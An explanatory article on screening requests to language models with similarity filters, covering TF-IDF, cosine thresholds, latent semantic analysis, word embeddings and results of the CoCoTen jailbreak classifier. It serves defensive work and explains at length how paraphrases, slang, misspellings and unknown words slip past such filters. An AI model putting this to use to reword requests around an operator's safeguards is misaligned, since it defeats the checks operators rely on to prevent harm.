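# Latent semantic similarity as a filter for harmful and paraphrased requests to language models

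## What a similarity filter does

A similarity filter screens requests to a language model by comparing each one with stored requests that people have labelled as harmful. It converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and blocks a request if its vector is close enough to the stored ones. The filter might catch a reworded harmful request that a list of banned words would miss, but this depends a great deal on how the operator builds the vectors.

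The filter runs before the model, so a blocked request never reaches it. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) class such checks as prompt-level defences in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*. An operator can put one in front of any model and update it as attacks change, without modifying the model. A guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe, can run at the same point.

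### Harmful requests, paraphrases and reframings

A harmful request is one that the operator does not want the model to fulfil because the answer would help someone do harm. People decide what counts as harmful, first in a policy and then by labelling individual requests, and they don't always agree. A jailbreak is a request written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Many harmful requests, such as "How do I steal a wallet?", are undisguised and so are not jailbreaks. An operator who fills the store from a collection of published jailbreaks may therefore include few plain questions of this sort.

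A paraphrase changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning. For example, "What is the way to swipe a billfold?" is a paraphrase of the wallet question. Reframing places the request in a new setting or gives it a stated purpose, for instance by moving the theft into a short story. This can change the correct verdict, because an operator may be willing to help a novelist describe a pickpocket in general terms. An evaluator can give a paraphrase the same label as the original request, but has to judge each reframing separately. An experiment that reports a single rate of missed rewordings for both is therefore hard to interpret.

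### From text to vector

The simplest way to turn a request such as "How do I steal a wallet?" into a vector is to count its words. *Scoring, term weighting and the vector space model* (2009), a chapter of the information retrieval textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, describes this as the bag of words. The vector has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, holding the number of times that word occurs in the text. The wallet question has a 1 in six coordinates and a 0 in all the others. Word order is ignored, so the chapter's example sentences, "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", get identical vectors.

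Raw counts treat "a" and "steal" as equally important. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that shrinks as the word becomes common across the collection:

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log \frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here tf(*t*,*d*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in text *d*, *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and df(*t*) is the number of texts that contain *t*. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. Because df(*t*) counts texts rather than total occurrences, two equally common words can get different weights. In a collection of Reuters news stories, "try" and "insurance" each occur about 10,400 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 stories and "insurance" in 3,997, so "insurance" gets the higher weight.

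To compare two vectors **x** and **y**, most filters use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The numerator grows with every word that the texts share. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so pasting a request twice into the same message leaves its direction, and therefore its score, unchanged. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Word counts are never negative, so their cosine cannot fall below 0, but other kinds of vector can produce values as low as −1.

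Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose the operator stores three labelled requests and takes document frequencies from a log of 10,000 requests. "How", "do", "I" and "a" each occur in 5,000 of them, which gives each a weight of 0.301 with logarithms to base 10. "Steal" occurs in 10 and gets a weight of 3. "Wallet", "purse", "clean", "sell" and "bike" occur in 100 each and get a weight of 2. The wallet question then has these similarities to the stored requests:

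| Stored request | Label | Cosine, raw counts | Cosine, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I steal a purse? | harmful | 0.833 | 0.701 |
| How do I clean a wallet? | harmless | 0.833 | 0.413 |
| How do I sell a bike? | harmless | 0.667 | 0.034 |

The purse question and the cleaning question tie on raw counts because each shares five of its six words with the request. TF-IDF ranks the purse question higher because it shares the rare word "steal" with the request. But TF-IDF weights words by rarity rather than harm, so "steal" would have a lower weight in a log full of questions about theft.

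Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses the table of word counts so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Designers of filters for language models now more often use sentence embeddings. A pretrained neural encoder produces one vector for the whole text, in which no single coordinate stands for a word. The cosine formula is the same for embeddings as for TF-IDF vectors, but the scores differ, so a threshold chosen for TF-IDF vectors does not carry over to embeddings.

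### From score to decision

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to filter prompts with sentence embeddings. The operator collects attack prompts that researchers have published or testers have found, embeds each with the same encoder, and stores the labeled vectors in a database built for fast similarity search. When a user sends a prompt, the filter embeds it with that encoder (vectors from different encoders aren't comparable), computes its similarity to the stored vectors, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The operator adjusts the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable in that setting, and adds new attacks as they appear. Adding an entry requires no retraining, so the operator can respond quickly when a new jailbreak starts to circulate. The paper also claims that the method catches paraphrased attacks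 and misses few variations of known ones, but this needs to be measured for each encoder and set of stored attacks.

The threshold has no natural value. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software that embeds two texts, computes their cosine and compares it with a constant. Frias read 11 candidate places in the code and found 9 real gates of this kind, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The sample is tiny, and such gates mostly do jobs other than filtering requests, like removing duplicate documents or reusing cached answers, but the range is still strikingly wide. One production gate had a threshold of 0.60, but all 71 pairs of texts that Frias ran through it scored above 0.83, so it gave the same result every time. Whoever sets the threshold needs to look at the scores that real texts get first.

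A filter can also change the model's instructions instead of blocking the request. Wong and colleagues use the score to choose among system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's text. These range from mild guidance to a strict refusal policy.

### Four decision rules

A filter with one stored example only has to check whether a request's similarity to that example passes a threshold, but when there are thousands of examples, the operator needs a rule for turning many similarity scores into one decision.

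The most direct rule takes the request's highest similarity to any stored harmful example and blocks the request if that exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would block the wallet question, whose TF-IDF similarity to the purse question is 0.701. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) describes a defence based on this rule that uses sentence embeddings. The defence first reduces the user's query to an abstract "essence" and embeds that. If the similarity to at least one stored attack vector exceeds the threshold, the system retrieves the five closest vectors. Otherwise, the query goes to a separate classification step rather than being accepted automatically. The rule's weakness is that a single mislabelled or atypical entry in the store can block a request.

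A vote among the nearest neighbours reduces that risk. *Vector space classification* (2009), a later chapter of the same textbook, describes how to find the *k* stored texts closest to the new one and assign the majority label among them. Common choices for *k* are 3 and 5, odd numbers that make ties less likely, though some people use 50 to 100. The store must also contain harmless requests. In the worked example, with *k* = 3, the plain vote is two to one for harmless, so the filter lets the wallet question through. Weighting each vote by its cosine instead gives 0.701 for harmful and 0.447 for harmless, so the filter blocks the question. According to the chapter, weighted voting is often more accurate. With either method, the filter has to search the whole store for each request unless it uses an index to narrow the search.

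Comparing the request with a class average is much cheaper. The operator averages the vectors of all known harmful requests once,

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i$$

and the filter blocks whatever falls within a set distance of **μ**, or above a set cosine. Wong and colleagues compute their risk score this way, from the average embedding of known unsafe prompts. The catch is that an average describes a class well only if the class is roughly a ball. *Vector space classification* gives the example of news about Burma, which became Myanmar in 1989: the stories may form two clusters, and their average can land between them, close to neither. Harmful requests run from theft to stalking to fraud and worse, so a single average over all of them probably has this problem badly.

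A linear classifier gives each coordinate of the vector a weight *w* and compares the weighted sum with a cut-off *b*. It assigns the text to the class if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > b$$

Training finds a linear classifier's weights and cut-off from labelled harmful and harmless examples. The textbook shows a linear classifier for news about interest rates, where "rate" has a weight of 0.67, "discount" 0.46, "world" −0.35 and "dlrs" (dollars) −0.71. A text made of these four words scores 0.07, just over the cut-off of zero. The negative weights matter most because they let a word count as evidence against the class. Cosine similarity to a harmful example doesn't allow this. An extra word can lower the score, but only by as much as any other extra word of equal weight. Because a linear classifier learns from labels which differences matter, it's a stretch to call it a similarity filter.

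All of these rules rely to varying degrees on what the textbook calls the contiguity hypothesis: texts of one class lie together in one region of the space, and the regions of different classes don't overlap. Whether this holds depends on how the texts are represented. For example, the word "I" helps distinguish texts by a single author from texts by a group, but many systems delete common words before counting, and changing the threshold can't recover that information.

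### Counting the mistakes

A filter can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Refusing harmless requests, often because they contain words common in harmful ones, goes by the name of over-blocking. Suppose testers run 1,000 labelled requests through a filter and get these invented counts:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
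| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, here 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, 40 / (40 + 860) = 0.044. Even with a false positive rate of only 4.4%, a third of the blocked requests are harmless, and that share grows as harmful requests get rarer.

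F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For these counts, F1 is 0.73. An ordinary average of precision and recall would overrate useless filters. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1, so its average is at least 0.5 whatever the traffic, but its F1 is only 0.0002 if one request in 10,000 is harmful.

Precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate all describe a filter at one threshold. To judge the scores themselves, testers move the threshold through its whole range and plot recall against the false positive rate. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC, or AUROC in some papers. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation,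 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless requests tend to score higher. A filter with a high AUC can still perform badly if its operator sets the threshold in the wrong place.

### Six requests to try on any filter

Suppose the operator now adds the wallet question to the store, and users send the following.

| | Request | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | How do I steal a wallet? | Block |
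| B | What is the way to swipe a billfold? | Block |
| C | How do I stop someone stealing my wallet? | Allow |
| D | Do not tell me how to steal a wallet | Allow |
| E, first | How can a parent track a stalker? | Allow |
| E, second | How can a stalker track a parent? | Block |

B is a paraphrase of A, so the filter should give it the same verdict. In C the user wants protection from the theft. D would be odd as a chat message but natural as an instruction from someone setting up a chatbot for a child, and it asks for nothing an operator would want to withhold. The two requests under E use the same seven words. Some policies forbid help with tracking anybody, but under a policy that lets a worried parent keep an eye on a stalker, the filter should allow the first request and block the second. A filter that blocks all six requests gets three right, and so does a filter that blocks none.

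## How latent semantic analysis measures similarity

The paraphrase "What is the way to swipe a billfold?" shares only the word "a" with "How do I steal a wallet?", so their TF-IDF similarity is close to zero and a filter that matches words will miss the paraphrase. Search engines had the same problem earlier, because people often search with words that the document they want doesn't contain. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues developed latent semantic analysis (LSA) to address this problem. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), they cite a finding that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. "Steal" and "swipe" may hardly ever occur in the same text, but they occur with many of the same other words, and LSA treats that as evidence that they are similar.

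### The word-by-document matrix

LSA starts from a corpus, a collection of texts that can be far larger than the filter's store of labelled requests. The operator counts how often each word occurs in each document and puts the counts in a matrix **A**, with one row per word and one column per document. A toy corpus of three documents, "steal wallet", "swipe wallet" and "bake recipe", gives this matrix:

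| | steal wallet | swipe wallet | bake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| swipe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wallet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a bag of words, so word order is already lost. Each row is a vector for one word. "Steal" and "swipe" never appear in the same document, so the cosine between their rows is 0, the same as for "steal" and "bake".

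Weighting the counts first generally improves the results. Deerwester and colleagues kept the raw counts, because they wanted to test the basic method by itself. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, replaced the count $f_{ij}$ of word *i* in document *j* with

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\ln(1+f_{ij})}{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in document *j*. Because of the logarithm, the tenth occurrence of a word in a document adds less than the first. $H_i$ is the word's entropy, which grows as the word spreads over more documents. A word that occurs once in each of two documents has an entropy of 0.69, and one that occurs once in each of 1,000 documents has an entropy of 6.91, so a single occurrence of the commoner word gets about a tenth of the weight. TF-IDF does a similar job, but entropy also depends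 on how evenly a word spreads over the documents that contain it. A word confined to one document has an entropy of zero, which would mean dividing by zero. Landauer and Dumais kept only words that occurred in at least two documents, so they never met this case. "Steal" occurs in just one document of the toy corpus, so the example continues with raw counts.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into three:

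$$\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^{T}$$

**U** has a row for each word and **V** has a row for each document. Their columns are the new dimensions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. **S** is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values in order of size. Each dimension describes a pattern of words that occur together and the documents they occur in, and its singular value measures how much of the matrix that pattern accounts for. Multiplying the three matrices gives back **A** exactly.

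LSA keeps only the *k* largest singular values, along with the matching columns of **U** and **V**:

$$\mathbf{A}_k = \mathbf{U}_k\mathbf{S}_k\mathbf{V}_k^{T}$$

No other matrix built from *k* dimensions comes closer to **A**, if closeness means the sum of squared differences between cells.

The toy matrix has singular values √3, √2 and 1. In the first dimension "steal", "swipe" and "wallet" have the weights 1, 1 and 2, all divided by √6. The second dimension contains only "bake" and "recipe", equally weighted. The third has a positive weight for "steal", a negative weight for "swipe" and zero for everything else, so it holds nothing but the contrast between the two verbs. Dropping it leaves the following, where the last column gives each word's row of $\mathbf{U}_2\mathbf{S}_2$, the coordinates for comparing words:

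| Word | Row of **A** | Row of **A**₂ | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| swipe | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| wallet | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| bake | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| recipe | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

"Steal" and "swipe" now have a cosine of 1, although they never occur together, because both occur with "wallet". "Bake" still has a cosine of 0 with both of them because no document connects baking with theft. The rebuilt matrix also gives "swipe" a value of 0.5 in the document "steal wallet", which does not contain the word.

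Deerwester and colleagues show the same effect with the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers and four about graph theory. After they reduce the matrix to two dimensions, "trees" gets a value of 0.66 in the title "Graph minors: A survey", which doesn't contain the word, while "survey", which is in the title, falls from 1 to 0.42. They intended this, because they regarded an author's choice of words as a noisy sample of the words that would have suited the topic. They say they picked the titles so that two dimensions would be enough, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

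### Placing a new request

A user's request won't be among the documents in the corpus, so the filter has to find a place for it in the compressed space. If **q** is the request's vector of word counts, its coordinates are

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \mathbf{q}^{T}\mathbf{U}_k\mathbf{S}_k^{-1}$$

Apart from a rescaling of the axes, this puts the request at the average position of its words. A document from the corpus, put through the formula, lands exactly where the decomposition had already placed it. In the toy corpus the stored request "steal wallet" is at (0.71, 0). Three new requests, reduced to the words that occur in the corpus, compare with it as follows:

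| Request | Known word | Coordinates | Raw cosine | Latent cosine | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the way to swipe a billfold? | swipe | (0.24, 0) | 0 | 1 | Block |
| Where did I leave my wallet? | wallet | (0.47, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | Allow |
| How do I bake bread? | bake | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | Allow |

With LSA, the filter now catches the thief's paraphrased request, but the request from the person who has mislaid a wallet gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. Raw counts did worse in one respect, since they ranked the lost-wallet request above the paraphrase.

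The compression that detected the paraphrase also causes the tie. It raises the cosine between "steal" and "wallet" from 0.71 in the raw matrix to 1, although one is a crime and the other is an object. LSA gives words similar vectors when they occur in the same documents or alongside the same words, which happens with a topic and its misuse as well as with synonyms.

Adding harmless text about wallets doesn't help here. If the corpus gains a fourth document, "clean wallet", the singular values become 2, √2, 1 and 1. With two dimensions kept, "clean" also has a cosine of 1 with "steal". Labelling "clean wallet" as harmless would change nothing, because the decomposition uses only counts. In a real corpus, "steal" occurs in many documents unrelated to wallets and the operator keeps hundreds of dimensions, so the cosines would be well below 1. Appearing with "wallet" would still make the words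 more similar.

### A test on synonyms

Landauer and Dumais tested how well LSA recognises synonyms when it has a realistic amount of text. They took the first 2,000 characters or less of each of 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students, a total of 4.6 million words. They built a matrix with one row for each of the 60,768 words that appeared in at least two samples, then reduced it to about 300 dimensions.

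The test consisted of 80 retired questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). For each question, candidates pick which of four alternatives is closest in meaning to a given word. For LSA, the researchers picked the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. This got 51.5 questions right, or 64.4%. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. Students also tended to choose the wrong alternatives that had higher cosines in LSA, with a correlation of 0.44 across the three wrong alternatives on an average question.

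This was an impressive result for a method that starts from word counts. But in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) point out that a test of as few as 80 questions raises doubts about statistical significance, so they generated a similar test with thousands. With 80 questions, a score of 64.4% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The task is also easier than a filter's, because a synonym question only requires picking the closest of four words, whereas a filter has to apply one threshold to every request, including requests that share a topic with a harmful one.

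### How many dimensions to keep

The number of dimensions, *k*, controls how much LSA merges. In the toy corpus there are only three choices:

| Dimensions kept | steal–swipe | steal–wallet | steal–bake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

If LSA keeps only one dimension, "bake" has no vector to compare. If it keeps all three, it reproduces the raw matrix, and the synonyms' vectors separate again. "Steal" is never closer to "swipe" than to "wallet", however many dimensions LSA keeps.

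Latent semantic analysis did far better on the synonym test with an intermediate number of dimensions than with very few or with no reduction. Landauer and Dumais report scores, corrected for guessing, of 13% with two or three dimensions, 45–53% in a fairly broad region around 300, and 16% with no reduction. They explain the benefit with an example. A man estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He gives these estimates to a woman over the telephone and adds that all three houses are on the same straight road. She can tell that the estimates contain errors, because on a straight road the two short distances must add up to the long one, and she corrects them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions improves every estimate. If the road had been curved, forcing the houses onto a line would have made the estimates worse.

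The operator of a filter doesn't know in advance how many dimensions, *k*, to use. Landauer and Dumais tried many values of *k* on the 80 questions and report the results from the most successful runs, which they acknowledge benefits somewhat from chance. The scores also dipped at 200 dimensions, which they couldn't explain. Deerwester and colleagues chose *k* in much the same way, by checking how well the system retrieved documents for a set of queries. On a collection of medical abstracts, average precision (here the share of returned documents that were relevant) rose from 0.25 with 10 dimensions to 0.52 with 100. In other small applications, performance rose and then fell as they added dimensions. An operator can choose *k* the same way using labelled requests, but needs a separate set of requests to measure the filter afterwards.

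### What the corpus changes

Deerwester and colleagues found that LSA outperformed plain word matching on one collection of documents but not on another. On 1,033 medical abstracts with 30 queries, average precision was 0.51 for LSA and 0.45 for word matching. The advantage was largest at high recall, when the searcher wants nearly all the relevant documents, including those that use different words from the query. On 1,460 information science abstracts with 35 queries, average precision was 0.11 for both methods.

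The result on the medical collection may overstate how well LSA works. As far as Deerwester and colleagues could tell, whoever built that collection had pooled the results of keyword searches for the 30 queries, so the relevant documents probably formed unusually isolated clusters. They thought the information science abstracts were too alike to separate easily, and that many of that collection's queries were vague. A filter has to distinguish stealing a wallet from losing, cleaning or protecting one, which seems closer to the information science case than the medical one.

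More text generally helps LSA learn a word, even text that doesn't contain it. Landauer and Dumais replaced test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of samples, from 2 to about 22 on average, and varied the total number of samples from 2,500 to 30,473. LSA distinguished the right synonym better when the word appeared in more samples, and when there were more samples without it. Landauer and Dumais estimate that around three quarters of what LSA learned about words came from text that didn't contain them. An operator therefore has reason to build the space from a large body of ordinary text and place the much smaller store of harmful requests in it. Short documents don't seem to be an obstacle, since the synonym score hardly changed when Landauer and Dumais cut the average sample from 151 words to 73.

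The corpus also has to reflect how users use words. An encyclopedia probably contains few examples of "swipe" in the sense of theft, and without them LSA has no basis for placing the word near "steal". Different forms of a word are a related problem, because LSA gives "steal" and "stealing" separate rows and can connect them only through the documents. In the encyclopedia space, "perception" and "perceptual" had a cosine of 0.84, but "comprehension" and "incomprehensible" had only 0.25. On the information science abstracts, a search system that reduced words to their stems scored 0.14 and LSA scored 0.11. When Deerwester and colleagues gave LSA the same stems, it performed about as well as that system, but no better.

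### Words missing from the corpus

"Billfold" doesn't occur in the toy corpus, so it has no row in **U** and the filter ignores it. The filter places the paraphrase correctly only because the corpus contains "swipe". In the memo example of Deerwester and colleagues, the query "human computer interaction" also loses "interaction", but the other two words are enough to find all five relevant titles. Six of the 80 synonym questions included a word that the encyclopedia lacked, and Landauer and Dumais gave LSA a score of 0.25 for each, the expected value of a guess.

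If none of a request's words occur in the corpus, its vector is all zeros and the cosine is undefined, because the formula divides by the vector's length. The operator has to decide in advance whether the filter should pass such requests, block them or send them to another check. If a request has only one known word, its score is hardly more reliable, since it depends entirely on that word. The problem will come up most with slang, misspellings and new names for things, which are also common ways of rewording a request. The usual practice of trimming the vocabulary makes it worse. Deerwester and colleagues dropped every word that occurred in only one document, although they describe very rare words as often highly informative.

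The operator can add a new word without repeating the decomposition by folding it in, which means placing it at the average position of the documents that contain it. For example, if the new document is "steal billfold", its only known word is "steal", so the document is placed on the theft dimension, and "billfold" is placed there too. "Billfold" then has a cosine of 1 with "steal", "swipe" and "wallet". Folding-in is an approximation because it keeps the existing dimensions, while a new decomposition would produce somewhat different ones. Deerwester and colleagues left open how much an operator can add before repeating the decomposition.

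### One vector for several senses

LSA gives each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. Deerwester and colleagues give the example of "bank", whose vector is a weighted average of its different senses and may not be close to any of them. They consider LSA to handle synonyms well but ambiguity only partially.

"Swipe" has the same problem. Suppose the toy corpus gains the document "swipe card" and a second copy of "bake recipe". The two largest singular values are now 2, for baking, and about 1.85, for everything else. If LSA keeps these two dimensions, "card" has a cosine of 1 with "steal", even though the two words never appear in the same document and no other word appears with both. They are connected only because "card" appears with "swipe", "swipe" with "wallet", and "wallet" with "steal", which treats two senses of "swipe" as one. A customer's question about how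 to swipe a card at a till would therefore look like a question about stealing.

Landauer and Dumais used the word "fly" to measure how their encyclopedia space blurs a word's senses into one vector. The vector for "fly" had a cosine of 0.69 with "insect" and 0.53 with "airplane", but only 0.01 with "baseball", so the baseball sense had practically disappeared. Context can partly make up for this. When they averaged the vectors of all the words in "The player caught the high fly to left field", the result was closer to "baseball" (0.31) than to "insect" (0.17) or "airplane" (0.18), although the sentence contains none of those three words.

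Averaging doesn't always pick out the intended sense of an ambiguous word. In another comparison, Landauer and Dumais used 56 short passages that each led up to an ambiguous word, such as "mole". They checked whether the average of the preceding words was closer to a word for the intended sense ("face", for a mole on the skin) than to one for the other sense ("ground"). The intended sense was closer in 37 passages, which is better than chance but still wrong about a third of the time. A typical request is shorter than these passages, so it has less context to average. Frequent words are also more likely to be ambiguous than rare ones. Landauer and Dumais found at least 60 words with two or more common meanings among the 400 most frequent in a standard count of English, and no more than 10 in a sample of 400 words that occurred only once.

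### The link to word embeddings

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues introduced a different way to get word vectors, which became widely known through the software package word2vec. Its most popular training method goes through a corpus one word at a time and adjusts two sets of vectors, one for words and one for their contexts (the few words on either side). Training raises the dot product (the sum of the products of coordinates) of the vectors for a word and a context that occur together, and lowers it for the word and randomly drawn contexts, called negative samples. Unlike LSA, the method does not explicitly decompose a matrix.

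Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it is closely related. They worked out which dot products are best for the training objective, and found that for a word **w** and a context **c**

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log n, \qquad \text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}$$

where *n* is the number of negative samples for each real pair. PMI, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For example, suppose a corpus yields a million word–context pairs, and "steal" is the word in 1,000 of them and "wallet" is the context in 2,000. Chance would put them together twice. If they occur together 20 times, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.30 with natural logarithms. With five negative samples, the best dot product is 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.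 Training therefore splits a table of co-occurrence statistics into two smaller matrices, as SVD does, without ever writing the table down.

The proof assumes vectors long enough to reproduce every value in the table. Real vectors are shorter, so training can only approximate the table, and it weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones, whereas SVD weights every cell equally. Levy and Goldberg found that applying SVD directly to a version of the PMI table gave vectors at least as good as word2vec's for judging word similarity, but word2vec did better on analogy questions. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) criticises the assumption about length and derives the same result without it. According to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018), GloVe, the other widely used set of word vectors at the time,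 also comes from implicitly factorising a table, in this case one of log counts.

The table behind word2vec has words as both its rows and its columns, which changes the wallet example. If each two-word document is its own window, "steal" and "swipe" both have "wallet" as their only context, so their rows have a cosine of 1 even before any compression. "Wallet" has "steal" and "swipe" as its contexts, so its cosine with "steal" is 0. Comparing single words therefore distinguishes a synonym of "steal" from a word that shares its topic. But a filter compares whole requests. If it adds up the word vectors in each request, the lost wallet request has a cosine of 0.82 with "steal wallet", while the paraphrase, still without "billfold", has 0.58.

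Both LSA and word2vec give each word a single vector. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) contrasts these static vectors with those from encoders like BERT, a neural network that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it, so that "swipe" can have one vector beside "card" and another beside "wallet". Most sentence embeddings come from such encoders, which Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't cover. Encoders may still be related to LSA. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of how a network learns to predict the next word, and finds that the time it takes to learn a dimension is inversely proportional to the dimension's singular value, so it learns those with the largest values first. The analysis leaves out too much of a real encoder to predict whether the encoder's vectors would separate a stolen wallet from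 a lost one.

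## Filters built on latent representations

There seems to be no published test of plain LSA as a filter for requests to language models. The nearest use is in *Characterizing Phishing Threats with Natural Language Processing* (2015), which applies LSA with 100 dimensions to 158 documents to see whether CVs from a phishing campaign matched the topics in its targets' research profiles. It produced plots for an investigator to read and did not classify any message. Evidence about filters therefore has to come from related methods. CoCoTen also compresses counts of words that occur together, and its developers tested it on jailbreaks. Most of the other methods use sentence encoders.

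### Word pairs in CoCoTen

While LSA counts which words occur in which documents, *CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) counts which words occur near each other within each prompt. It slides a window along the prompt and adds to the count for each pair of words inside the window. The counts are stored in a matrix with a row and a column for each word in the whole collection of prompts. The paper's main results use a window of five words.

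A window of two words, which counts only neighbours, is easier to follow by hand. "How do I steal a wallet?" then gives five pairs: how–do, do–I, I–steal, steal–a and a–wallet. "How do I steal a purse?" shares four of these and "How do I clean a wallet?" shares three, although the two tied on raw word counts. The purse question shares more pairs only because the word that differs is at the end, where it has one neighbour instead of two, and not because pairs capture harm. The paraphrase "What is the way to swipe a billfold?" shares no pairs with the wallet question, so any link between them has to come from compression.

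Kadali and Papalexakis stack the matrices of all the prompts into a tensor, a block of numbers with three axes: word, word and prompt. They then apply CP decomposition, which approximates each cell by a sum of products:

$$x_{ijm} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{mr}$$

Here $x_{ijm}$ counts how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other in prompt *m*. For each of the *R* components, the *a* and *b* values describe a pattern of word pairs, and $c_{mr}$ measures how strongly prompt *m* shows that pattern. The method roughly extends singular value decomposition from matrices to three-way tables. The main experiments use *R* = 10, so each prompt becomes ten numbers. An unlabelled prompt then takes its label from the labelled prompts nearest to it.

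As baselines, Kadali and Papalexakis trained a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest on TF-IDF vectors. An SVM separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. They also tested BERT, for which they report one score per dataset. The table gives F1 scores with 20% and 0.5% of the prompts labeled.

| Dataset | CoCoTen, 20% | SVM, 20% | Forest, 20% | CoCoTen, 0.5% | SVM, 0.5% | Forest, 0.5% | BERT |
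|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Classification | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

With 20% of the labels, CoCoTen is about level with the word-count classifiers on two datasets and well behind on the other two. With 0.5% of the labels it is far ahead, which Kadali and Papalexakis make their main result. But most of the baseline scores at 0.5% are what a classifier would get by giving every prompt the same answer. If half the prompts are jailbreaks and a classifier labels every prompt a jailbreak, its F1 is 0.67 for jailbreaks and 0 for harmless prompts, which averages to 0.33. The SVM scored between 0.32 and 0.34 on all four datasets, so it had probably learned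 nothing.

That isn't surprising, because 0.5% of these datasets is about 7 to 20 prompts. The random forest improves quickly as labels are added. With 2% of the data labelled, it beats CoCoTen on Jailbreak LLMs (0.71 to 0.69) and WildJailbreak (0.77 to 0.70) but still trails on the other two. CoCoTen's advantage therefore matters mainly to an operator with a few dozen labelled prompts or fewer.

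CoCoTen also uses more text than the SVM and the forest, which learn their decision rules from the labelled prompts alone. Its tensor decomposition includes the prompts it has to classify, so those prompts help shape the ten components. LSA vectors of the same prompts, with the same nearest-neighbour step, would have been a fairer baseline and would also have shown whether word pairs add anything to ordinary co-occurrence.

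A live filter can't work this way, because a new request isn't in the tensor. The operator could add it and repeat the decomposition, which would be slow, or keep the word patterns fixed and look for the ten numbers that best reproduce the new request's matrix:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_R} \sum_{i,j}\Big(x_{ij} - \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_r\Big)^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem and serves the same purpose as folding-in does for LSA. It also ignores words outside the original vocabulary. Kadali and Papalexakis leave live use to future work, so their scores don't measure it.

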